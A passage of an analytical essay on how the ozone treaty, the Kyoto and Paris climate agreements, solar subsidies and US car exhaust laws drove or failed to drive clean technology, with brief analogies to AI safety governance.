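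In October 1986 DuPont announced that, given the right incentives, it could have alternatives to CFCs on the market in volume within five years, and it supported an international freeze on CFCs. Sunstein thinks its reasons remain unclear but suggests that it worried about its reputation and expected to beat foreign producers at making the new chemicals. CFCs had come off patent, earned little profit and brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret.

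If the suspicion was right, the technology came before the treaty. The economist Eugenie Dugoua tested this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023). She counted how many US patents and scientific articles each year mentioned any of 14 chemicals that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Because other chemical research might also have been growing, she compared these chemicals with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with the ozone layer. She kept the 28 pollutants whose earlier trends most resembled those of the substitutes, and adjusted for differences in the subjects of the patents and articles.

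Before 1987, the numbers of patents and scientific articles on the substitutes were low and flat. Afterwards, each substitute gained about 21 more patents a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400 per cent over the earlier average of 5.4. Scientific articles rose by more than 500 per cent. The difference became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles.

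Many patents mention several of the chemicals, and this method counts them more than once. Dugoua therefore also treated all 14 chemicals as a single unit and compared it with a weighted mixture of pollutants that had followed the same path before the treaty. This gave increases of about 135 per cent for patents and 177 per cent for articles. These estimates are smaller but safer to rely on, and they are still large.

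Companies that had been hiding finished substitutes should have rushed to patent them once the treaty created a market, before a competitor could. Monthly patent counts instead rose gradually. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 per cent of the patents. Patents also increased for chemicals used only in industrial processes that consumers never see, so public pressure is an unlikely explanation.

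Some of Dugoua's evidence supports the idea that companies had a head start. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and another American producer, Allied, applied for some patents that later inventors cited heavily. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, and one was already in large-scale production. But companies did not know how toxic most of them were, how to make them cheaply or how to adapt existing equipment to them. Her figures also cover everything that followed from the treaty up to the early 1990s, including the London and Copenhagen decisions and the American law that put them into effect, so they cannot isolate the effect of the 1987 signing.

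### The case that the treaty was simply cheap

Sunstein explains the treaty's success mainly by American self-interest. The EPA estimated costs and benefits for the United States in billions of 1985 dollars, counting mostly the skin cancer deaths avoided by 2165:

| | US cost | US benefit | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States acts alone | 21 | 1,373 | 10.4% | 49% |
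| Montreal Protocol | 21 | 3,575 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times its costs even if no other country had acted. Sunstein argues that it had no temptation to free ride, so it did not face the problem that treaties usually exist to solve. He still thinks an agreement was useful, because some other countries would have cut less or not at all without one.

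Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, make a similar argument about countries in general. They found that countries with higher national incomes tended to make larger CFC cuts in the late 1980s. They concluded that the cuts were consistent with governments acting separately, because richer countries would cut more if each country chose only as much protection as suited it.

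Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of Murdoch and Sandler's emission figures were estimates that filled gaps in the data, and that these estimates overstated the cuts. When he repeated the analysis with figures that countries had reported to the United Nations, the pattern did not hold. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that their figures were the ones policymakers had at the time. That is a fair point about what governments believed, but Wagner's figures are a better guide to how much they cut emissions.

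Sunstein's argument is harder to dismiss, since few countries have ever had so much to gain from a treaty. But a favourable balance of benefits and costs did not lead the United States to act alone. It imposed no major new limits on CFCs between the aerosol ban and the treaty. This is imperfect evidence, because the EPA made its estimates only shortly before the Montreal meeting. Still, the table shows a good reason for waiting. Because other countries' use was growing, acting alone would have prevented only about a third of the ozone loss expected by 2050 and almost none of the loss expected by 2100.

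The estimated cost also covers a 50 per cent cut. Companies could achieve much of this cut by recycling CFCs, leaking less and using substitutes that were already available. Ending all use in refrigeration and air conditioning required new chemicals, and negotiators could not agree to it in 1987 but could three years later. Dugoua suggests that the modest first cut made companies innovate, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut and made governments willing to agree to it.

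Events after 1987 fit this account better than the idea that companies already had the answers. In 1989 DuPont forecast that chemicals called HCFCs, which do much less damage to ozone, would replace 30 per cent of CFC use by 2000. Four years later it had cut that forecast to 11 per cent and expected nearly half of the replacement to come from methods that used no related chemical. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved over $300,000 a year. DuPont's first forecast would not have been so far off if the company had already had the solution.

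Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the EPA, told Inside Climate News that industry opposed the treaty right up to the signing and thought it had blocked the deal. At an event he held in Montreal on alternatives to CFCs, companies disclosed almost nothing. After the signing, they reviewed the alternatives they had and found more than they had expected. ICI changed its position too, and by 1990 the European Community was asking for a complete phase-out.

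Existing technology probably made the first cut in CFCs cheap enough to agree on, and the treaty then probably brought about most of the technology that made a full ban possible. Both depended on unusual luck. The harm was skin cancer, which voters understood and feared. President Reagan, who overruled sceptics in his own administration, had twice had skin cancers removed. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make their replacements.

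### The replacements become a problem

Many of the replacements were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so do not deplete the ozone layer, but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 Barrett proposed phasing them out through the Montreal Protocol or a new treaty like it. He pointed out that by eliminating CFCs, which also warm the planet, the ozone treaty had done more for the climate than the Kyoto climate treaty was meant to do.

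Members adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. It requires rich countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036 and most developing countries to cut them by 80 per cent by 2045. From 2033, it bans trade in HFCs with countries outside the amendment. It keeps the treaty's earlier methods, including the fund that pays poorer countries' extra costs.

The American chemical industry lobbied for the Kigali Amendment. Inside Climate News reports that companies and Republican senators urged the first Trump administration to join, but the White House delayed, and the Senate approved the amendment only in 2022. American firms had already developed the next generation of coolants and stood to sell more of them. In the 1980s, according to Rabe (2026), several large American firms were likewise securing patents on newer chemicals and saw an advantage in a treaty that would spread their use. In both cases,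 companies that were ahead wanted the law to close the market for the old product. The new chemicals gave companies a reason to lobby for a treaty but did not remove the need for one.

### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

Countries check each other mainly through the production, import and export figures that each one reports. These reports have obvious limits, and by 1997 CFC smuggling was serious enough that members agreed to license all imports and exports. Countries can also check without relying on anyone's honesty by measuring the chemicals in the air, where they stay for decades and spread around the world.

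In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, a chemical used mainly to make insulating foam, had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012 but then only about half as fast. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north. The scientists estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not explain the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

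Stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma helped to locate the source, because they record spikes of pollution when the wind blows from particular places. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used weather models to trace the air back, and found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, most of which came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest may have come from elsewhere in China or from regions that no station covered.

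In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-profit group, reported that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 level, and emissions from eastern China had also dropped.

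The timing suggests that exposure and Chinese enforcement ended the violation, and other members did not have to impose trade penalties. But it lasted several years under one of the best-designed treaties, and scientists could trace it only because two stations happened to be downwind. An AI company that secretly skipped its safety tests would leave no atmospheric evidence for a rival government to measure.

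The ozone layer is still recovering. Projections cited in Wikipedia's article *Montreal Protocol* show it returning to its 1980 level by about 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. Those dates match the 2022 assessment by the treaty's scientific panel, which assumed that countries would keep complying.

### What competition had not done by itself

The years from 1981 to 1986 are the best evidence on whether competition could have replaced the treaty. Several large chemical companies were competing, they knew which molecules were promising, and scientists had warned the public about CFCs. But the companies stopped their research, because a refrigerator maker would not pay several times as much for a coolant whose benefits went to the whole world. Consumers had given up spray cans, but the alternative was just as good and cost no more.

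After 1987 companies spent heavily on substitutes, and Dugoua knows of no public programme that paid them to do it. The treaty had limited the supply of the cheap product for everyone, so a company that switched no longer had to fear losing customers to one that didn't. DuPont had insisted on broad participation, warning that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. Hundreds of new firms then joined the search, and competition produced a better range of solutions than the market leader had forecast.

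Governments paid for poor countries to adopt replacement chemicals, which companies had no reason to do, and shut countries outside the treaty out of markets, which companies had no power to do. Even a cheap substitute would not have been enough everywhere, since Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 to save money decades after legal alternatives became available.

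## Climate: two treaties without enforcement and the race to sell solar panels

Governments began negotiating on climate change in the early 1990s, soon after the ozone treaty had started to work. At first they copied its structure, with a general convention in 1992 and a protocol with binding limits in 1997, but they left out its trade bans. Nearly every industry burns coal, oil or gas, which releases carbon dioxide (CO2), so a ban on goods whose production releases CO2 would have stopped most world trade.

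The climate treaties therefore show what countries do when nobody can punish them for doing too little. Climate is also the best example of competition supplying a public good. During the long negotiations, Japan, Germany and China each paid to build a solar industry for its own reasons, and panels became so cheap that countries that had not helped fund the industry could afford them.

### Kyoto set binding targets but could not enforce them

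The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to bring their greenhouse gas emissions about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no emissions limits. Like the ozone treaty, Kyoto could take effect only after enough large polluters had ratified it, which took until February 2005.

A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, and could not sell emission allowances in the meantime. The penalty was weak because countries negotiated their own targets for the next period. A country that expected to be punished could ask for a looser target or refuse one. It could also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

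The United States negotiated a Kyoto target of 7 per cent below 1990 levels but never ratified the treaty. In July 1997 the Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries from limits, and President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001. American emissions rose 17 per cent between 1990 and 2008, according to Inside Climate News' *Rich Nations’ Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods*.

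Canada did ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that the country would withdraw, and said that staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on other countries' emission credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, and Canada paid nothing.

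### Less carbon at home and more in the imports

Most countries with Kyoto targets stayed in the treaty, and many reported large emissions cuts. IPS's *CLIMATE CHANGE* (2011) reported cuts since 1990 of 21 per cent for Germany and almost 11 per cent for France. But these figures do not show how much of the cuts Kyoto caused. Much of East German industry closed after reunification in 1990, for example, which would have cut emissions without a treaty. Countries that expected their emissions to fall anyway may also have been more willing to accept a target.

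Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, tried to get around this problem by using membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and genocide. Governments that favour international agreements tended to join both the court and Kyoto, but joining the court doesn't itself change a country's emissions. Economists call a variable like this an instrument. By using only the part of the Kyoto commitment that court membership could predict, they hoped to exclude the effect of countries' private expectations about their own emissions.

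They also measured emissions in two ways. A country's domestic emissions come from its own factories, cars and power stations. Its carbon footprint counts the emissions from making everything it consumes, wherever that happens, and excludes emissions from making its exports. If a German carmaker switches from German to imported steel, Germany's domestic emissions fall, but the footprint of a German car buyer does not.

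A working-paper version of *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* estimated that Kyoto cut domestic emissions by 7 per cent in the countries with targets. The treaty did not lower those countries' footprints, and their imported emissions rose by 17 percentage points relative to domestic ones. Barrett, in *Getting to Zero*, quotes the paper's conclusion that Kyoto "has had at best no effect on world-wide emissions."

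This shift of emissions to countries without limits is called carbon leakage. Simple accounting also provides evidence of it. Inside Climate News reported that Europe's 6 per cent cut in CO2 shrank to 1 per cent once imports and exports were included, and that British emissions fell by 28 million tonnes at home while the country's carbon footprint grew by more than 100 million.

The accounting can't show that Kyoto caused the shift, because China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and its exports would have boomed anyway. Using court membership as an instrument helps, but it is open to doubt because the court's members are disproportionately European and Europe's trade was changing for other reasons. Later estimates depend heavily on how researchers treat Eastern Europe, and some put leakage at only about 4 per cent of the emissions embodied in trade. It is safer to conclude that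 leakage cancelled some of Kyoto's gains than that it cancelled all.

Still, a 7 per cent cut is more than one might expect from a treaty with hardly any penalty, and Felbermayr (2018) concluded that Kyoto did affect outcomes. Governments that had signed often met their commitments at home, and the treaty failed mainly because it covered too few countries. AI rules could fail in the same way. If one country required expensive safety tests, a company could run its riskiest experiments in a data centre somewhere else, and the first country's record would improve though no one would be safer.

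### Paris lets each country choose its own target

The Paris Agreement of 2015 got nearly every country to join by asking much less of them. Each country sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years that should go further than the last. Countries must report their emissions, experts review the reports, and every five years the members assess their combined progress. The agreement obliges countries to submit targets but not to meet them, and the committee that oversees compliance must be "non-punitive".

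The hope was that countries would promise more, and keep their promises, if others were watching. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this shortly before the Paris meeting, in an experiment described by Inside Climate News. Players put poker chips into a shared pot, and all won a large payout if the pot was big enough to prevent a "catastrophe". As with the climate, they knew only roughly how much that would take. They agreed on a common goal, then pledged individual contributions. Some groups also reviewed one another's pledges, as countries do under Paris.

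The groups that reviewed pledges set higher goals and promised more. But most players contributed less than they had promised, and the reviews barely raised total contributions. A game with poker chips can't show how governments will behave over decades, because governments face voters and lobbyists and the players did not. But it does isolate the weakness in the design. Players feared contributing a lot and losing anyway because others held back, and the reviews did little to reassure them.

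India's coal plans show the problem outside the laboratory. In 2015, shortly before it signed, India announced that it would double its coal production. Barrett complained that the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders" instead of offering to pay the extra cost of a cleaner alternative. The Multilateral Fund had done this for refrigerators.

An American president could join the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, and a later president could leave it just as easily. The United States withdrew in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. It is also leaving the 1992 convention on which both treaties rest, effective 27 February 2027, according to the formal notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

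The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges each year with what their shared goals would require. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. If every country kept its current pledges, emissions would be 11 to 15 per cent lower by 2035. According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the cut would need to be about 24 per cent to keep warming below 2°C and 45 per cent to bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100.

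These pledges would lead to 2.6°C of warming by 2100, and current policies to 2.8°C. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight* (2026) reports that projected warming under the pledges is 0.1°C higher than a year earlier, partly because the United States has left. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered.

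The Paris Agreement also depends on consensus, whereas members of the ozone treaty can outvote a minority. In November 2026 the Paris members met in Antalya, Turkey, and could not agree on a main decision, because a small group refused any mention of fossil fuels and a larger group refused a text without one, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026).

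The EU now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement. This is the closest climate policy has come to the ozone treaty's trade bans, and it could reduce leakage. Developing countries see it as a penalty imposed from outside. Many of them considered the Antalya text too weak on such measures, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026).

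### From Japanese roofs to Chinese factories

Bell Laboratories in the United States made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. For years cells were so expensive that they were used mainly on satellites. Japan imported nearly all of its oil, and the 1973 oil crisis led its government to begin a long research programme into other sources of energy in 1974.

In 1994 Japan began paying about half the cost of a rooftop solar system. It lowered the subsidy as prices fell and ended it in 2005. By then Japanese electronics firms such as Sharp led the world in making panels.

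Germany created a much larger market. A law passed in 2000 obliged grid companies to buy solar electricity at a fixed price for 20 years. The price was about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times what other electricity cost, and households paid for it through their bills. Anyone with a roof could now make a safe profit from panels. Germany is not a sunny country, but in 2010 it installed about 7 gigawatts, more than a third of all the solar capacity added in the world that year. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, though panels produce their full output only in strong sun.)

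Chinese companies supplied much of this market. Shi Zhengrong, who had studied solar cells in Australia, founded Suntech in Wuxi in 2001 with money the city arranged. Other cities offered solar companies cheap land, tax breaks and help with loans, and by 2008 China made more panels than any other country and exported almost all of them.

For several years, Germany's demand hardly lowered panel prices, because panel makers and computer chip makers were competing for scarce purified silicon. Chinese firms and others built new silicon plants, and when these opened around the time of the financial crisis, prices collapsed. European governments then cut their subsidies, so in 2011 China introduced its own fixed price for solar electricity, and its home market soon became the largest in the world.

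The table gives approximate prices and capacities.

| Year | Price of a panel, per watt | Capacity installed worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $100 | less than 0.001 GW |
| 2000 | $5 | 1 GW |
| 2010 | $2 | 40 GW |
| 2015 | $0.70 | 230 GW |
| 2019 | $0.40 | 600 GW |
| 2024 | $0.10 (Chinese exports) | 2,000 GW |

The world added seven times as much solar capacity between 2013 and 2025 as forecasters had expected in 2015, according to Xinhua's *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026), a Chinese report on UNEP's figures.

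### What made panels cheaper

A solar panel's cost depends on factors such as how much silicon it uses, how much sunlight it converts and how large the factory is. In 2018 Goksin Kavlak and colleagues estimated how much such factors had contributed to the fall in cost since 1980, and what had caused each one to change. Barrett reports their finding that public and private research accounted for 59 per cent of the fall, economies of scale for 22 per cent and learning by doing for 7 per cent.

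Much of the research was private, and companies may have done it only because subsidies had created customers. These figures therefore show how costs fell, but they don't settle who deserves the credit or whether governments should simply have paid for laboratories.

Todd Gerarden's *Demanding Innovation* (2023) examines the effect of subsidies to people who buy solar panels. He modeled competition among the world's panel makers from 2010 to 2015, with each company deciding how much to spend on improving its product based on expected sales. He then removed the subsidies from the model to calculate what would have happened without them.

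Even if the subsidies had not affected innovation, they would have raised the number of panels installed worldwide by 49 per cent. That was worth more than $15 billion to people other than the buyers, mainly through less pollution. Counting the extra innovation raised this benefit by at least 22 per cent. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how companies plan ahead. They also cover a short period when panels were already fairly cheap, so the effect of Germany's early spending could have been larger.

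Gerarden's more relevant finding is that when one country's subsidy led panel makers to innovate, every country got better panels, because the makers sell all over the world. Governments that set their subsidies separately can therefore free ride on one another, as they do with emission cuts.

Chinese cities adopted solar policies at different times, and many never adopted one. *Ray of Hope? China and the Rise of Solar Energy*, by Ignacio Banares-Sanchez, Robin Burgess and colleagues, used these differences to compare each city that adopted a policy with a weighted mixture of cities without one, much as Dugoua compared the CFC substitutes with other pollutants.

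Cities that subsidised solar production or innovation gained solar companies, output and patents, and the gains lasted. Subsidies for installing panels did much less for the local industry. This is compatible with Gerarden's finding that subsidies to buyers led to innovation. A city that pays its residents to install panels adds very little to a manufacturer's worldwide sales, and the residents can buy panels made elsewhere. Germany's subsidy, by contrast, was large enough to change what the whole industry expected to sell.

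Subsidies for solar buyers and producers probably depended on each other. Germany paid for the demand and China for much of the supply, and no treaty assigned them these roles.

### Why governments kept paying

China had no emission limit under Kyoto, and the United States had rejected the treaty, yet both subsidised solar power for reasons that had little to do with protecting the rest of the world from climate change. Chinese city leaders wanted jobs, tax revenue and export earnings, and the national government wanted an industry that China could lead. The United States introduced a 30 per cent tax credit for solar systems in 2006, in a law mostly about energy supply. Japan also supported solar power, because it wanted to depend less on imported oil.

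Germany is a partial exception. The Green Party was in the governing coalition in 2000 and wanted to replace both fossil fuels and nuclear power, so concern for the climate did matter. But supporters also promised exports, and many of the new factories opened in the former East Germany, where unemployment was high.

In each case a government could show its own voters a benefit from the spending, and lower emissions abroad were a by-product. A rival's success then became a reason to spend more, because governments do not want to be left out of a profitable industry that their neighbours are building. By contrast, when a neighbour cuts emissions, a government can do less itself.

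Hoel and de Zeeuw's model predicts this kind of outcome once a technology is worth its price to each buyer. Panels reached that point in most countries when solar electricity became cheaper than electricity from new coal or gas plants. Pakistan, for example, imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, largely because households and businesses wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power.

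Research can also help before a technology is that cheap. Barrett argues that governments may benefit from funding research because it lowers the tipping point, even if the cost savings alone would not justify it. In the ten-country example with falling costs, the tipping point was seven countries. If research cut the first adopter's cost from 2.9 to 2.0, four would be enough. If it cut that cost below 1, a country would adopt the technology even if no others did.

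Nobody needs to verify that countries such as Pakistan use their solar panels, because the owners paid for them and want the electricity. A country that stays out of the race to make panels loses little, since it can import them. But a country that refuses to use them has to buy more expensive power, which is a kind of penalty.

AI safety tools could spread like this only if, like panels, they benefit the buyer as well as everyone else.

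### What cheap panels leave undone

A power company that buys cheap solar panels can keep its coal plants running, and if demand is growing, it can sell the power from both. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that solar, wind and electric vehicles met two-thirds of that year's growth in energy demand. The remaining third would normally have raised emissions.

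Instead, CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are on course to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The main reason is a 1.9 per cent fall in emissions from oil, probably a short-term result of the conflict in Iran, while emissions from coal will rise by 0.6 per cent. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise, so total emissions could still rise.

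Solar and wind power still avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, according to Xinhua. CSIRO counts 40 countries whose fossil emissions fell significantly between 2016 and 2025 while their economies grew, compared with 22 in the previous decade. But avoiding an increase does not stop the harm, because CO2 keeps accumulating as long as emissions continue. In AI, a race that produced excellent safe models would likewise leave unsafe models on the market, unless buyers preferred the safe ones for every purpose or somebody withdrew the unsafe ones.

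Competition has also done little to advance work that yields no product to sell. UNEP's scenario for returning to 1.5°C requires removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the atmosphere this century. Planting trees does some of this. New methods, such as machines that filter CO2 out of the air, offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions each year, according to the Global Carbon Project. Few people buy these machines because the owner gets no benefit that the rest of the world doesn't also get.

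Some industries sell a product but gain nothing by making it cleanly. Steel made with hydrogen does the same job as steel made with coal and usually costs more. Aircraft could burn synthetic fuel, and ships could burn ammonia made with renewable power, but Barrett notes that switching to ammonia would require changes to engines, ships and ports. No shipowner would want to go first. Barrett recommends separate treaties for such industries, in which countries agree on a technical standard that becomes easier to adopt as more of them adopt it. Electric cars are an intermediate case, since drivers value them but laws created much of the early market.

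Competition also makes governments want to keep foreign rivals out. The United States put tariffs on Chinese panels in 2012, and the EU did so in 2013. Their panel makers had reason to complain, because Chinese subsidies had helped drive several of them out of business, but tariffs make panels more expensive for buyers. John Helveston, Gang He and Michael Davidson (2022) estimated that buying from a global market, instead of relying increasingly on domestic producers, had saved American installers $24 billion, Chinese installers $36 billion and German installers $7 billion. They calculated that if countries turned to domestic producers from 2020, panels would cost 20 to 25 per cent more in 2030.

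Since 2022 the United States has also blocked goods linked to forced labour in Xinjiang, a region that produced a large share of the world's solar-grade silicon. A country may have good reasons to refuse a rival's cheap technology, and it will probably have more with AI. A government that accepts a rival's solar panels might still refuse to run that rival's safety software in its power grid or army.

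The race was also expensive. German economists estimated in 2012 that the panels installed by the end of 2011 would cost German electricity customers about €100 billion in subsidies over 20 years. Much of the industry the subsidies were supposed to build went bankrupt. Q-Cells, the world's largest maker of solar cells a few years earlier, filed for insolvency in 2012. Germany cut its subsidies, and new installations fell from more than 7 gigawatts in 2012 to under 2 in 2014.

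If China had not become a large buyer by then, progress might have slowed a lot. Rivalry kept at least one country paying for fifty years, but each stopped when the cost became embarrassing, and no other country was obliged to take over. Chinese companies now have the opposite problem of too much capacity. By 2024 they could make about twice as many panels as the world was installing, and several of the largest were losing billions of dollars.

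### Did Paris steer the money?

Supporters of the Paris Agreement would say that this account wrongly separates the agreement from the competition to sell clean technology. Companies invest in factories that last for decades, so they care about what governments will want in 2040. A goal that nearly every country has endorsed leads them to expect that demand for clean energy will keep growing. Narita and Wagner suggested that a distant, non-binding target could work this way.

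Mongabay's *record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout report says* (2025) cites the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit, a British research group, as finding that global CO2 emissions rose by 18.4 per cent in the decade before the Paris Agreement and by 1.2 per cent in the decade since. Projected warming by 2100 fell from 4°C to 2.6°C. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP credited the agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy.

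The emissions comparison depends on whether land use is included. The 1.2 per cent figure fits the Global Carbon Project's total for fossil fuels and land-use change combined, and emissions from land use, such as deforestation, have fallen. Fossil emissions alone were 10 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2015, according to CICERO's *New figures confirm* (2025). That is slower growth than before, but still substantial. Growth would also have slowed without the Paris Agreement, because China finished the most energy-intensive stage of its construction boom.

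The timing also weakens the argument. Panel prices had fallen by about two-thirds in the five years before the Paris meeting, and Japan, Germany and China had started their solar programmes long before that. Cheap solar may have made governments willing to sign, since they could promise cuts that no longer looked ruinous. The ozone treaty had a similar beginning, but unlike the Paris agreement, it then set limits that forced companies to resume work on substitutes.

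The evidence for national policies is better. Xinhua reports that UNEP's researchers found 69 large cuts in emissions by countries or industries between 2000 and 2020, and that 63 came within two years of a new or stronger climate policy. Governments often introduce climate policies, so some of these matches must be coincidence. Barrett cites an estimate that the EU's emissions trading system, which makes companies pay for permits to pollute, cut emissions by 3.8 per cent between 2008 and 2016. Most of these cases predate the Paris Agreement, although the agreement may have encouraged later ones.

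The Paris Agreement's effect on investment remains a guess, because there is no way to observe the same decade without it. It has probably helped a little by giving ministers who already wanted clean energy an argument to use against colleagues who did not. Its effect would be easiest to see in a government that had no other reason to act, and the United States, which had a large supply of cheap gas and coal, left twice.

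## Car exhaust and electric cars: laws that demanded technology not yet on sale

The United States helped pay for solar panels, but it made carmakers pay to clean up exhaust themselves. In 1970 Congress set limits that no car on sale could meet and gave manufacturers about five years to meet them. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) examines this kind of law. Technology forcing means setting a standard that existing products cannot meet, so that firms must invent a way to meet it.

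No treaty required other countries to follow, but 67 countries, 36 of them developing, had adopted comparable limits by 2009, according to Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (2013). Smog mostly harms the city where the cars are, so a government that cleans up its cars keeps most of the benefit and has much less reason to free ride than it does with carbon dioxide. The spread of these limits is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a market can replace a treaty.

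### Ninety per cent by 1975

Engineers already knew roughly how to clean exhaust. A catalytic converter is a metal can in the exhaust system with a thin coating of metals such as platinum. The coating makes carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Distillations' *Clean Machine* (2015) dates the technology to the 1950s. But a driver who bought a converter would have paid for cleaner air that everyone else in the city breathed too.

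Carmakers had little reason to offer exhaust controls. In California in the 1960s, independent firms developed four exhaust devices, and the carmakers used none of them. According to a 2009 article from the Air & Waste Management Association, many of these firms then left the field because the state's process was too unreliable to justify investment. In 1969 the US government sued the big Detroit companies for colluding to suppress emission controls.

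The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975 than 1970 models. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, had to fall by 90 per cent by 1976. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, warned that the law could stop car production and "do irreparable damage to the American economy".

The EPA could postpone the 1975 limits once, by one year. A company applying for the delay had to show that it had tried in good faith to meet the limits and that no effective technology was available. The delay also had to be essential to the public interest, and the findings of a National Academy of Sciences study had to be consistent with it. Five companies applied in 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused them all. Four appealed, and in February 1973 a federal court told him to reconsider. The judges thought that wrongly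 refusing a delay was riskier than wrongly granting one, because a refusal could shut down production.

Ruckelshaus explained his second ruling in *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), which the US Senate published. The technology had improved a lot in a year. Six General Motors (GM) test cars had completed the required 50,000 miles, and three of them met the limits at the end, while two more came close. Ruckelshaus judged that models making up 66 per cent of sales would almost certainly pass. The National Academy of Sciences expected the controls to add about $160 to the price of a car. Chrysler reported that up to 40 per cent of its converters had failed, but admitted that drivers usually wouldn't notice the failure.

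Mass production worried him more, since the industry would need over ten million converters in the first year and had never made them in bulk. The warning was harder to dismiss because it came from Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, which stood to earn money from converters, as well as from carmakers, who wanted a delay.

In April 1973 he granted the year's delay and set interim limits. For California, where about a tenth of the country's new cars were sold, he chose the strictest limits so that every ordinary car would need a converter. The table gives the limits in grams per mile.

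| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim national limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim California limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Original legal limit, 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

GM fitted catalytic converters to nearly all its 1975 cars, including those for states where it could have sold them without converters. Because the converter cleaned the exhaust, GM's engineers could retune the engine to use less fuel, and after the 1973 oil crisis buyers would pay for better fuel economy.

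### Honda's engine and the limit that Congress relaxed

The law limited exhaust emissions and let companies choose how to meet the limits. Honda designed an engine with a small extra chamber beside each cylinder. A fuel-rich mixture ignited easily there, and its flame then burned a much thinner mixture in the main cylinder, which produced less pollution. Honda's cars could meet the 1975 limits without a converter, as could another engine from Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars. Both companies sold a large share of their cars in California, and Ruckelshaus expected the strict limits there to give the new engines an early test against conventional ones.

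Nitrogen oxides were a harder problem because they have to lose oxygen to become harmless, while carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons need to gain it. A "three-way" converter can remove all three pollutants at once, but only if the engine receives almost exactly the right ratio of air to fuel. This requires an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and electronics that keep adjusting the mixture.

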